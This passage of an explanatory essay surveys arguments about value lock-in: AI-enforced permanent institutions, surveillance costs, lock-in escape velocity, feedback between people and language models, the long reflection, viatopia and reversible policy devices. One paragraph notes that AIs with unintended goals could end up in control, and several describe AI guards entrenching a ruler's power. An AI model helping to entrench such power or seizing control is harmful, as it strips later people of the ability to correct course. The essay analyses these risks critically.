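But a disagreement between the copies doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the founders regarded some group of people as inferior. A working AI that has dealt with these people for fifty years concludes that they deserve equal rights, and a fresh copy rejects the idea. The working AI may have drifted, or it may have learned something. Finnveden and colleagues point out that, to prevent drift, an institution could keep its AIs away from any argument that might change their values. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and even technological progress. The case for a higher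 burden of justification rests on the possibility that later people will discover their founders' mistakes, and such an institution would stop them from doing so.

Natural disasters are rare, but they would matter over such long periods. Toby Ord put the risk that a natural event causes human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37%. An AI civilisation could be much harder to destroy. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. Machines with nuclear power or stored fuel could wait until the dust settled, then rebuild from copies kept elsewhere.

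The remaining threats come from other people. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. AI soldiers, engineers and officials would do all its essential work, so human supporters could no longer bring it down by refusing orders. A new technology would be less likely to help a rival, because the institution could adopt it first or ban it. Once people had invented everything they could, new technology would stop being a threat.

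A group might get this kind of dominance from a fairly small lead. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which growth speeds up, so that the size of an economy at time *t* is *e* to the power of *t*². An economy that is one unit of time ahead is then about 20 times as large as its rival at *t* = 1, and about 150 times at *t* = 2.

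Watching everybody would be expensive. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI guard for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the guards would cost about 7% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and the economy much larger. They also think far less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly needs to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving to found rival powers in space.

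### Feasible does not mean likely

All of this concerns what people could build, which Finnveden and colleagues explicitly separate from what people will build. They think the arguments about storage and outside threats are solid. They are less sure that AIs could keep the same motives, because they can't identify every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether.

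The argument also requires AIs that reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A dominant institution would find this problem easier than today's AI companies do, because it could settle for AIs of roughly human ability, test them slowly, and ban competing systems. But it would have to become dominant first. If developers build powerful AI without solving the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AIs with unintended goals would probably end up in control. That outcome might be just as permanent, even though no human chose it.

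The likelihood of lock-in also depends on politics and on what people want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the technology would work, a 30% chance that some group would then become dominant, and a 20% chance that this group would want to fix its values forever. The chance of all three is 3.6%, so someone can find the engineering plausible and still doubt that lock-in will happen.

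People might try to lock in values for several reasons. A group could begin by protecting itself for a few decades and decide later whether to go further. Two hostile countries might build AIs to enforce a peace treaty that neither trusts the other to keep. MacAskill adds that leaving values open can look reckless to someone who fears a fascist regime will take over later.

Finnveden and colleagues also offer a more abstract reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one. Even a 0.1% annual chance adds up to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. But if societies also leave these states at a similar rate, the same reasoning implies continued change. The argument is therefore a reason to expect lock-in only if the protections already described work.

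### Living longer, designing successors and holding territory

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds other ways in which values could persist, some of which don't need a single dominant institution.

People in power might live indefinitely, either because medicine stops ageing or because they copy their minds onto computers. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would solve the problem of succession but might not prevent revolt, since the copies would want to be in charge themselves. Finnveden and colleagues also observe that copies of one person may come into conflict because each cares about its own happiness.

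People who accept death could instead design their successors. Most new minds may be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then need no secret police, because his subjects would sincerely support him. Democracies would also be at risk. If parents in 1700 had been able to fix their children's moral opinions, many would have ensured that their children accepted slavery. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new people who start with fewer fixed views than their elders, much as the physicist Max Planck thought that science advances when older scientists die.

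The ability to rewrite one's own mind carries a similar risk. A believer might make himself permanently certain that his religion is true, or give himself a desire to obey his teacher and to keep that desire. Others might do the same because their community expects a visible sign of loyalty. Each person would make the change voluntarily but would never want to reverse it afterward.

MacAskill also considers a world in which defence stays much easier than attack. Conquest has ended many regimes, and castles and trenches protected their owners only until attackers found a way past them. If future technology permanently favoured defenders, the division of resources between countries at the start of that period could become permanent, changing only when owners chose to sell or give something away.

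The stakes would be highest in space. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to launch a one-kilogram probe towards each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. Whoever launched first could claim most of what anyone will ever own. The town in the earlier example could buy back its field or pass a law to take it. Later people would have no equivalent power over a star system if nobody could force its owner out.

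There is little evidence that defence would keep this advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that attacks would take a lot of resources because of the distances, and that a defender could surround a star system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. But they say they know of no standard discussion of the question, and acknowledge that in popular portrayals of war in space, whoever strikes first tends to have the advantage. A slower attacker might also get through the dust.

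### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is then 2,500, and a fall of a third would bring it to about 1,667. That would happen if, by 2100, a well-informed observer could put the chance of one outcome at about 79%, though we can't tell today which outcome it would be.

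He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and someone who accepted all of his mechanisms could reasonably choose a much smaller number. By his estimate, events this century will settle a lot about the long-run future but leave most of the uncertainty in place.

The estimate also depends on AGI arriving this century, and the forecasts differ widely. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system, which has to pass tests of both reasoning and robotics. Seventeen months earlier, in February 2025, the forecast for the same question was about two years sooner, in mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

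MacAskill cited a 2025 Metaculus forecast that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The experts' two figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

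Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. The Institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could pass the Metaculus tests without doing that. The Institute also said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we wouldn't know when lock-in becomes possible, because making AIs with sufficiently stable goals might take much longer.

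### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need the technology for permanent rule on the day it takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold on for 10 years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. If it can keep doing this, it has reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity.

Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each term. Its chance of surviving *n* terms is 0.9 to the power of *n*, which tends to zero. Now suppose the risk is 10% in the first term and halves each term after that. Its chance of survival then levels off near 81%.

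| Terms completed | Years in power | Survival if each term carries a 10% risk | Survival if the risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | about 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 27 | about 1.3 billion | 6% | 81% |

The constant risk is more worrying than it sounds, because each term is twice as long as the one before. A government that faced a 10% risk in every term would still have a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. If its terms stayed at ten years, it would have a 17% chance of lasting just 170 years. A government can therefore last extremely long if its risk per year halves with each term, but to have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, it also needs its risk per term to keep falling.

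The risk per term must also fall quickly enough. If it were 10% divided by the number of the term (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the chance of survival would still tend to zero, although very slowly, with 47% left after a thousand terms. MacAskill's argument therefore requires rulers to get better at holding power so fast that the risks of all future terms add up to a finite total.

When the risk halves, the government has a 19% chance of ever losing power, and about 17 percentage points of that come from the first three terms, or 70 years. People who wanted to prevent its rule from becoming permanent would have their best chance early, while it still looked like an ordinary government with a limited hold on power.

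### Could values narrow without anybody planning it?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group could settle on a false belief without anyone trying to entrench it or hold on to power. Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. People who treat a model's answer as independent evidence may become more confident in opinions that the model learned from them.

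Suppose 100 people and one AI are trying to estimate the depth of a lake. Each person takes measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these reports and announces its own estimate, which each person then combines with their own measurements. Because the AI's estimate already includes each person's report, they all count their own evidence twice. They then report their new estimates to the AI with more confidence than before, and the AI counts the same evidence again.

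Let *N* be the number of participants, including the AI, so that *N* is 101 here. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as trustworthy as your own. Each round trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old reports by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold is therefore

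(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

If the left side is 0.9, an old report has about 0.5% of its original influence after 50 round trips. New measurements eventually outweigh it, and the group finds the true depth. If the left side is 1.1, the same report has 117 times its original influence after 50 round trips. Early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this model the group never settles on the truth once the left side is above 1.

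With 100 people, both weights only have to exceed 0.1, and with a million people, almost no trust would be needed. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. If the AI treated all its users together as a single witness, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the group would pass the threshold only if people trusted the AI *more* than they trusted themselves. The proof shows what would follow from a given amount of trust, but not how much trust people have. It also leaves out some sources of correction, such as fact-checking and what AIs learn without relying on people.

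Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 agents, all simulated by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model, which had taken its view from the agents. On all four topics, the agents' opinions started widely spread and ended close together near one extreme. This shows that the effect can occur when agents exchange arguments in words instead of numbers. It is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and the agents had no experiences that could prove it wrong.

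The third test used WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations between some 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. They then looked for a bend in the trend on the dates the website switched to a newer version of the model, because most other influences change gradually.

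On their main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version of the model may answer differently, which could change what people ask about even if it had learned nothing from its users. People who discuss a narrower range of ideas also haven't necessarily adopted a false belief, let alone one they can't give up.

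### Assistants that remember who we were

Personal AI assistants could keep people closer to their past values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose values adjust as social conditions change. Each person has an assistant that learns their values from past behaviour and, by acting on those values, pulls the person back towards them.

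Let *w* be how quickly people adapt to new conditions, *m* how quickly the assistant updates its picture of its user, and *a* how strongly it pulls the user towards that picture. If conditions change at a steady rate, a person's values lag behind those conditions by (*a* + *m*)/(*mw*) steps. With the model's default settings (*w* = 0.05, *a* = *m* = 0.1), the delay is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the delay would be 24, so most of the added delay comes from an out-of-date picture of the user.

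The effect grows if institutions also follow public opinion. If institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people adjust to conditions, society changes at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce, even without any pull from assistants. The default pull reduces this to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people hold back their institutions and the institutions then give people less reason to change.

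They call the danger value lock-in, but it is much weaker than the kind in *AGI and Lock-in*. If conditions stop changing, the assistant eventually catches up with its user and stops pulling them anywhere, so it delays the change without preventing it. The model also keeps the same people throughout, so it applies within a generation and can't show what happens when new people replace them.

A more basic limitation is that the model treats whatever society currently rewards as the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that slow change would be valuable if society were abandoning human rights, since an assistant that reminded people of what they had believed five years earlier might protect them. The model is therefore a reason to worry about assistants that don't update, but it can't be used to determine how much people's values ought to change.

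### Would competition keep values changing?

The economist Robin Hanson has long expected competition to keep shaping what people value. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he imagined settlers spreading through space. Those who put the most resources into travelling further would reach the frontier first and leave the most descendants there. After many rounds, the people at the frontier would be good at expanding, whatever their ancestors had cared about.

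A small difference can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose two colonies start with economies of the same size. One grows by 2% a year, while the other spends a little on art and grows by 1.9%. If both could keep growing at these rates for five thousand years, the first economy would be about 135 times as large as the second. A society that wanted to preserve its love of art might have to give it up or become irrelevant.

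One reply is that a patient society could copy its rival, putting everything into growth until the competition ended and then returning to art. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AIs may pursue wealth and power equally well whatever they ultimately want, in which case competition would no longer favour some values over others. But this works only for values that can be postponed. A society that cared about treating its workers well would fail by its own standards if it mistreated them for five thousand years in order to compete.

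The other reply is that a dominant institution could prevent the competition, or that permanent defence could make it harmless. Both are possible, but Hanson would question these assumptions. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will gain enough control to stop selection, and much less about whether computers can store values accurately.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated human brains, Hanson also expected minds to become less flexible with experience, so that younger ones would have to replace them. An institution could avoid this by returning to fresh copies of the original mind, but each new copy would have more history to catch up on than the last and would have to rely on somebody else's summary of it.

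Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In 2021 he called lock-in one of the weak points of his argument. He thought advanced technology could remove many of the usual causes of change, such as ageing and natural disasters, but competition might continue. If it did, people in later centuries would still have a chance to change course, and this century would be less special.

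### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill also draws on history. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares some periods to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". The US Constitution is a good example, with 11 amendments in its first six years in force and only 16 since.

Eric Schliesser doubts that history follows this pattern as reliably as MacAskill suggests, and the Constitution also partly supports his doubt. After 1804, Americans went 61 years without an amendment. They then adopted three in five years, including the one that abolished slavery. Someone who judged from the first 75 years would have concluded that the Constitution had become fixed. It is also hard to know at the time whether a period is early or late, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

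A dominant institution with loyal AI soldiers could prevent a civil war like the one that made those amendments possible. That is a reasonable reply if such an institution exists, but it means the historical pattern adds little to the argument. Past institutions became rigid and then changed after all, so the prediction that future ones will stay rigid has to rest on the new technology.

### Might reflection bring values together?

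People who start with very different values might end up agreeing if they thought for long enough. This could happen if there are moral truths that careful reasoning tends to discover. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such convergence would limit their claim. An institution that kept investigating moral questions couldn't preserve just any values, because its conclusions would become more like everyone else's.

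The founders could still lock in their values by refusing to investigate, so convergence would protect the future only if the people in power wanted to keep thinking. A dictator might not, MacAskill argues, because nobody could make him defend his views and he would never have to meet anyone who disagreed. People who had altered their own minds to be certain of a religion or a political party would have no reason to reflect either.

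People can also agree on something false. In the lake example, a group above the threshold would agree on a wrong depth because its members kept hearing their own mistakes repeated. If a future society reached a moral consensus, we would want to know whether people had come to it independently and whether anyone who disagreed had been free to say so.

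## What if waiting also locks something in?

People who delay changing an institution keep living under the existing one, which may be just as hard to undo as its replacement. This is a serious objection to requiring stronger justification for choices that are hard to undo. Existing institutions were often entrenched by people who died long ago, and each year of delay gives more people a reason to defend them. If only new choices needed strong justification, a parliament in 1800 could have used that principle to put off abolishing slavery.

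In the earlier calculation, a council with a confidence of 0.6 in a permanent rule protecting farmland did better to wait, because waiting was worth 6 and adopting the rule at once was worth 4. That calculation assumed the farmland would still be there after the wait. If somebody builds on it first, the rule becomes useless. If the probability of this is *q*, waiting is worth only 6 × (1 − *q*), so the council should act now if *q* is above one third. If the building also does harm worth 10, the threshold falls to one eighth.

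Leaving that extra harm aside, the council should adopt the rule now if its confidence is above 0.8/(1 + *q*). The threshold is 0.8 if the opportunity is sure to last and 0.4 if it is sure to vanish, the same as for a now-or-never choice. The threshold exceeds 0.4 only because the council may be able to decide later, and it falls toward 0.4 as that becomes less likely.

### When both courses are irreversible

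Climate policy is a well-studied example. The American judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early is like buying an option, because greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and later cuts can't remove what people have already released. Sunstein accepts this point but thinks it leaves out the irreversible effects of cutting emissions. A power company that replaces its coal plants can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small. It may also switch to nuclear power, which carries lasting risks of its own. Policymakers are therefore often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

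Suppose new equipment costs a company 10 and has no resale value, and scientists will know in ten years whether the damage from its emissions is serious. If it is serious, the company will need the equipment anyway, and the extra emissions from waiting will have done permanent harm of *D*. If it isn't, buying the equipment now wastes 10. With a 30% chance of serious damage, buying now avoids an expected loss of 0.3*D* and risks an expected waste of 7. Buying now is better if *D* is above about 23, ignoring the interest saved by paying later. Because both mistakes would be permanent, permanence alone is not a reason to prefer either choice.

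Economists' models of this problem reach different conclusions, partly because they differ in what is uncertain. *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, describes a model by Pindyck in which more uncertainty about how costly pollution will be favours delaying investment in cleaner technology. In two-period models from 1996 and 1997, by Charles Kolstad and by Alistair and David Ulph, the answer depends on technical assumptions about the planner's preferences and how she learns.

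In Saphores and Carr's own model, the uncertainty is about how the amount of pollution in the environment will change. A planner can pay once, with no refund, to cut emissions permanently, and has to decide how much pollution to allow first. Waiting lowers the present value of the cost, while acting earlier reduces the damage. When the uncertainty is small, these effects oppose each other and there is no simple rule. When it is large enough, she should cut emissions immediately. This fits the model's assumption that harm rises faster than the amount of pollution, so an unexpected increase adds more harm than an equal decrease removes.

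Without uncertainty, there are two cases in which their planner gains nothing by keeping the choice open. If pollution is rising and cutting emissions costs little compared with the damage it prevents, she should invest immediately. If pollution is already falling, each year of delay reduces the benefit of investing but not the cost, so she should invest immediately or not at all.

These simplified models from the 1990s can't determine how fast any country should cut its emissions, but they do show that there is no general presumption in favour of waiting when both courses are irreversible. Sunstein concluded in 2008 that the likely losses from climate change were large enough to justify the irreversible expense of greater cuts, but he did not base this on a principle.

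### The reversal test

People may also overrate an arrangement just because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias and cite a study of electricity customers in California. Some of the customers had much more reliable service than others, and the researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable service, about 58% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the reliable service.

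The reversal test checks for this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, we can ask whether decreasing it would be better. If they think that would be worse too, they have to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Few possible levels can be better than those on either side of them, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

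The test can apply to an entrenched property rule. Suppose a town sells building plots on titles that last 99 years, after which the land returns to the town. A councillor proposes 60 years for new titles, and her colleagues say this would be harmful. She asks whether they would prefer 140 years. If they reject that too, they need to explain why 99 years is better than both.

They might answer that change is expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a possible defence of the status quo, and give the example of the United States keeping its non-metric units. But the proposal would not change existing titles, so nobody would lose years they had paid for. The town would pay for new forms and legal advice once, while any benefit of a better term would continue.

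Her colleagues might also say that the effects of shorter titles are too uncertain. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty supports the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, since the results could also be better than anyone predicted. They are right about rejecting a change permanently, but the chance to learn more can still justify postponing one that would be hard to undo. The council can fairly easily undo a new term for future titles by returning to 99 years for the next buyer.

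Bostrom and Ord designed a *double reversal test* to deal with objections of this kind. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe gene therapy can permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put poison in the water to prevent this. If so, it is hard to see why using the therapy would have been bad if there had never been a chemical.

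Suppose a court rules that the term of each of the town's titles begins only 39 years after the sale. The council cuts the written term to 60 years so that new titles still last 99 years from the sale. A higher court later overturns the ruling, so new titles will last only 60 years. If the council would then keep the written term at 60 years, it has little reason to think that choosing 60 years in the first place would have been a mistake.

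The test is weaker here than in the original example. Poisoning the water is plainly absurd, but a councillor could sensibly vote to restore the 99-year term because builders need it to repay their loans, and that would be the reason the test requires. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, and that they give less definite results for large changes. The tests also apply only to quantities that can go up or down by degrees, so they are little help in deciding whether the town should sell land at all. And if the councillors fail the test, that doesn't show that 60 years is better than 99, because the best term might be 140.

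### What an old institution may know

A conservative reply is that the 99-year term may have lasted because it works, for reasons that neither the councillor nor her colleagues could state. If the town shortens it, banks may unexpectedly stop lending for repairs on houses with twenty years left. This argument goes back to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution. *Order and the Reason to be Conservative* (Bushnell, 2022) develops it into the view that institutions preserve a society's historical experience, including practical knowledge about what to do.

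Bushnell doesn't think people should defend institutions only because they exist. Different people value the same institution differently, so one person's attachment to it gives nobody else a reason to keep it. He thinks conservatives should care about the experience an institution contains, and this can sometimes support reform.

The reply resembles a defence that Bostrom and Ord consider for biological traits. The human heart, for example, is probably close to the best size for the body, because evolution would have removed much worse sizes. They argue that this reasoning works only if the trait does the same job today as when it evolved, with the same drawbacks, and if evolution had enough time to find the best version. What helped our ancestors reproduce must also be what makes life go well now.

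The last condition is the hardest for old institutions to meet. A property rule can survive because it serves everyone or because the owners it benefits sit on the council. Footbinding lasted for about a thousand years because any family that stopped alone would have been worse off. So an institution's age is better evidence when the people it burdens have been free to change it. If fifty towns tried different terms, could easily switch, and mostly ended up near 99 years, the councillor would have good reason to hesitate. She would learn much less from the age of a term that one town has kept since its landowners wrote it.

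### The long reflection

If societies can err both by acting and by waiting, one response is to create a safe period for thinking. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low and stable level, then work out what is worth aiming for, and only then try to achieve it. He and MacAskill call the middle stage the *long reflection*. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

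The reasoning is an extreme form of the argument for option value. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years before humanity settled the stars or committed itself to one kind of civilisation. If humanity lasted a billion years, the debate would take up only 0.001% of that time. He thought the delay would be worthwhile because people have so often been confident in moral views that were terribly wrong. Even Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended slavery.

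Stocker objects that this gets the order of events wrong. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and creating either is the kind of decision people are supposed to postpone until they have reflected. The same goes for altering human intelligence or extending human life so that people can reflect better.

A long reflection would also be hard to sustain. Stocker points out that whoever breaks it first might claim most of the galaxy, so anyone who expects others to break it has a reason to go first. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that some group succeeded in breaking it, the reflection would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. He considers whether powerful computers could finish the reflection in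 days. That would avoid much of the problem, but people would still have to get safely through the time it took to build the computers.

Hanson argues that the control would have to go much further than preventing wars or space launches. Many small choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could realistically reverse. To prevent all such changes for centuries, a government would have to supervise ordinary life everywhere. People might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could also keep it going forever.

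Such control could also suppress the variety that makes reflection useful. MacAskill wants more cultural and political experiments, but he has also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Under such control, a culture that valued large families or exploration could argue for its way of life but not practice it. A milder version would forbid only a few changes, such as settling other star systems. It would need much less control but would leave more of the future to accident.

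Later people also might not reason better. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad, so they would need to fix these flaws as well as spend more time thinking. Stocker suspects that the philosophers of a long reflection would defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle did. A static society might also give people fewer chances to find out that they were wrong. Moral theorists who only have to impress their colleagues may not have to change their minds the way an engineer does when her bridge falls down. These are all guesses about a society that has never existed, and while they give reasons to doubt that more time is enough, they don't show that less time would be better.

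Keeping options open is itself a value that later people might reject, as Stein notes in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book. Stein still considers it the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. Later generations can close some of the options they don't want, but they may be unable to reopen any that were closed before them.

### What viatopia changes

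MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate stage in which society is heading for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with solving only the most urgent problems one by one. He compares a society pursuing viatopia to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they know where they should be going.

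In a viatopia, people could reflect while they kept building and trading. The long reflection, in which society pauses, is only one possible version, so Stocker's and Hanson's objections to holding the whole world still for thousands of years don't apply to every version.

Viatopia also has a different standard for success. A long reflection succeeds in its first task if people avoid irreversible decisions, but a viatopia must be on course for a good future. Forethought's list of helpful conditions includes keeping many futures possible, as well as people who are able and motivated to reflect, debates that better arguments tend to win, and very low catastrophic risk. A society could keep every option open and still fail this standard because nobody cared about finding out what was right, while another might meet it after ruling out some options, such as building a weapon that could kill everyone.

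The proposal largely does not solve the problem of control. One of its conditions is that nobody can easily overturn the structures that make up a viatopia, so somebody must entrench those structures and decide what belongs in them. It is also hard to judge whether a society is on track for an outcome that nobody can describe. Forethought calls its list of conditions provisional and leaves the details to later essays, so viatopia describes the goal better than the long reflection did but does not yet include a plan for reaching it.

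### Who will hold the option?

The value of keeping an option open depends on how the people who later hold it will use it. In the farmland example, waiting was worth 6 because the council would adopt the rule only if it turned out to be good. Suppose instead that the next council wants to follow the evidence with probability *m*. Otherwise its members will profit from the rule and adopt it even if they know it is bad, which is worth 2 on average. Waiting is then worth 2 + 4*m*, compared with 4 for adopting the rule now, so waiting is better only if *m* is above one half.

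If the people in power don't want to correct an injustice, giving them more time and better information achieves very little. This is a strong reason not to treat open options as valuable in themselves. Someone who cares about the long-term future might do more good by changing who makes the decisions, or what those people care about. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

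The present council's members may be just as selfish as their successors, so the risk of selfish successors doesn't justify deciding everything now. People who want to entrench a policy also have a reason to think badly of whoever comes next. More councils will follow the next one, and if each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to correct the error, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the next twenty will. An option can therefore be worth keeping through many bad councils, provided that they can't stop a better one from taking over. That makes it especially important to prevent officials from entrenching their own power, even when their current policies seem harmless.

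### Those who refrain may lose

People who leave their values open to revision may lose to people who don't. Imagine two political movements that can each use a period in power to entrench their values in the courts and schools. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If both entrench, they fight over every institution and get 3 each. If only one entrenches, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each movement does better by entrenching whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did than if both did.

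An enforced penalty of more than 2 for entrenchment would make restraint the better choice for both movements, but somebody has to be strong enough to impose it on either one. The same problem arises between countries. MacAskill expects that, without any limits on competition, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. People may therefore have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox".

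Hanson thinks this remedy could be worse than the problem. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that a power able to organise a long reflection or limit competition between nations could permanently impose its own values. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulation would make them converge much faster. He also doubts that anyone will soon be able to take over the world, so he sees less need for protection against a takeover.

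There may be checks on competition other than world government. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* also discusses strong global coordination and the lasting advantage for defenders that MacAskill considers. Such an advantage could protect open societies without anyone having to govern their rivals.

Where some enforcement is necessary, a body allowed only to stop any one movement from cancelling elections or banning its rivals needs less power than one that must prevent every lasting change, and it leaves more for later people to decide. But it would still have to be able to defeat the strongest movement, so Hanson's worry doesn't go away entirely. Anyone who proposes such a body should have to explain what would stop it from using that strength for itself.

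### Comparing what each course closes off

When every option closes something off, a council has to decide which needs stronger justification by comparing what each would close off, for how long, and for whom. It can't settle the question by calling one option "waiting".

Suppose the town has already granted its field permanently to a company, which has fenced off a spring that 200 nearby households used. Some residents want the council to leave the grant alone. Others want it to buy the field and divide it permanently among the households. The company is willing to rent out access to the spring for ten years.

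| Course | What it forecloses | For how long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grant alone | Use of the spring | Until a later council can afford the field | The households and their children |
| Buy and divide the field | The company's farm, and other public uses of the land | As long as the new owners refuse to sell | The company's workers and later residents |
| Rent access for ten years | The money spent on rent, and a buyout during the lease | The money is gone for good, but the buyout is possible again after ten years | Present taxpayers, and households that want land |

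People should have to give a stronger justification for a choice that closes off more options, for longer, and for people with less say in the decision. Here, that makes renting the easiest choice to justify. Those who would leave the grant alone are proposing no change, but they still have to explain why the households should go without water. Anyone who wants to divide the field has to explain why later residents should have no use of it.

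The three comparisons won't always give the same answer, and no formula can combine them. Losing access to clean water for two years could be worse than losing a park forever. When the choice is between a severe short loss and a mild long one, the council has to estimate how likely and how large each loss is, as in the example of the company's new equipment. It should also ask the people who would bear each loss, because a council of landowners may underestimate how much a dry spring would harm others.

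If the company refuses to rent, both of the council's remaining options could last for generations. Supporters of the grant can still cite the company's jobs, the cost of a buyout, and what the town has learned from years of living with the farm, if the households were free to complain about it. But they have to show that these outweigh the loss of the spring, and it isn't enough that the company got there first.

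## How can a choice be kept open to correction?

A ten-year lease is easier to justify than a permanent grant because it ends unless somebody renews it. Legislatures, landowners and the founders of international bodies have used several similar devices to raise *r*, the chance that later people will undo a mistake, mostly by changing who has to act and how much they have to pay.

### Laws that expire

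A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters then have to find time for a renewal bill and win every vote on it, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to do the same for a repeal bill. Opponents can end the law by blocking the renewal once. Madison's warning that good laws would lapse too still applies, so sunset clauses suit laws whose lapse would do little harm.

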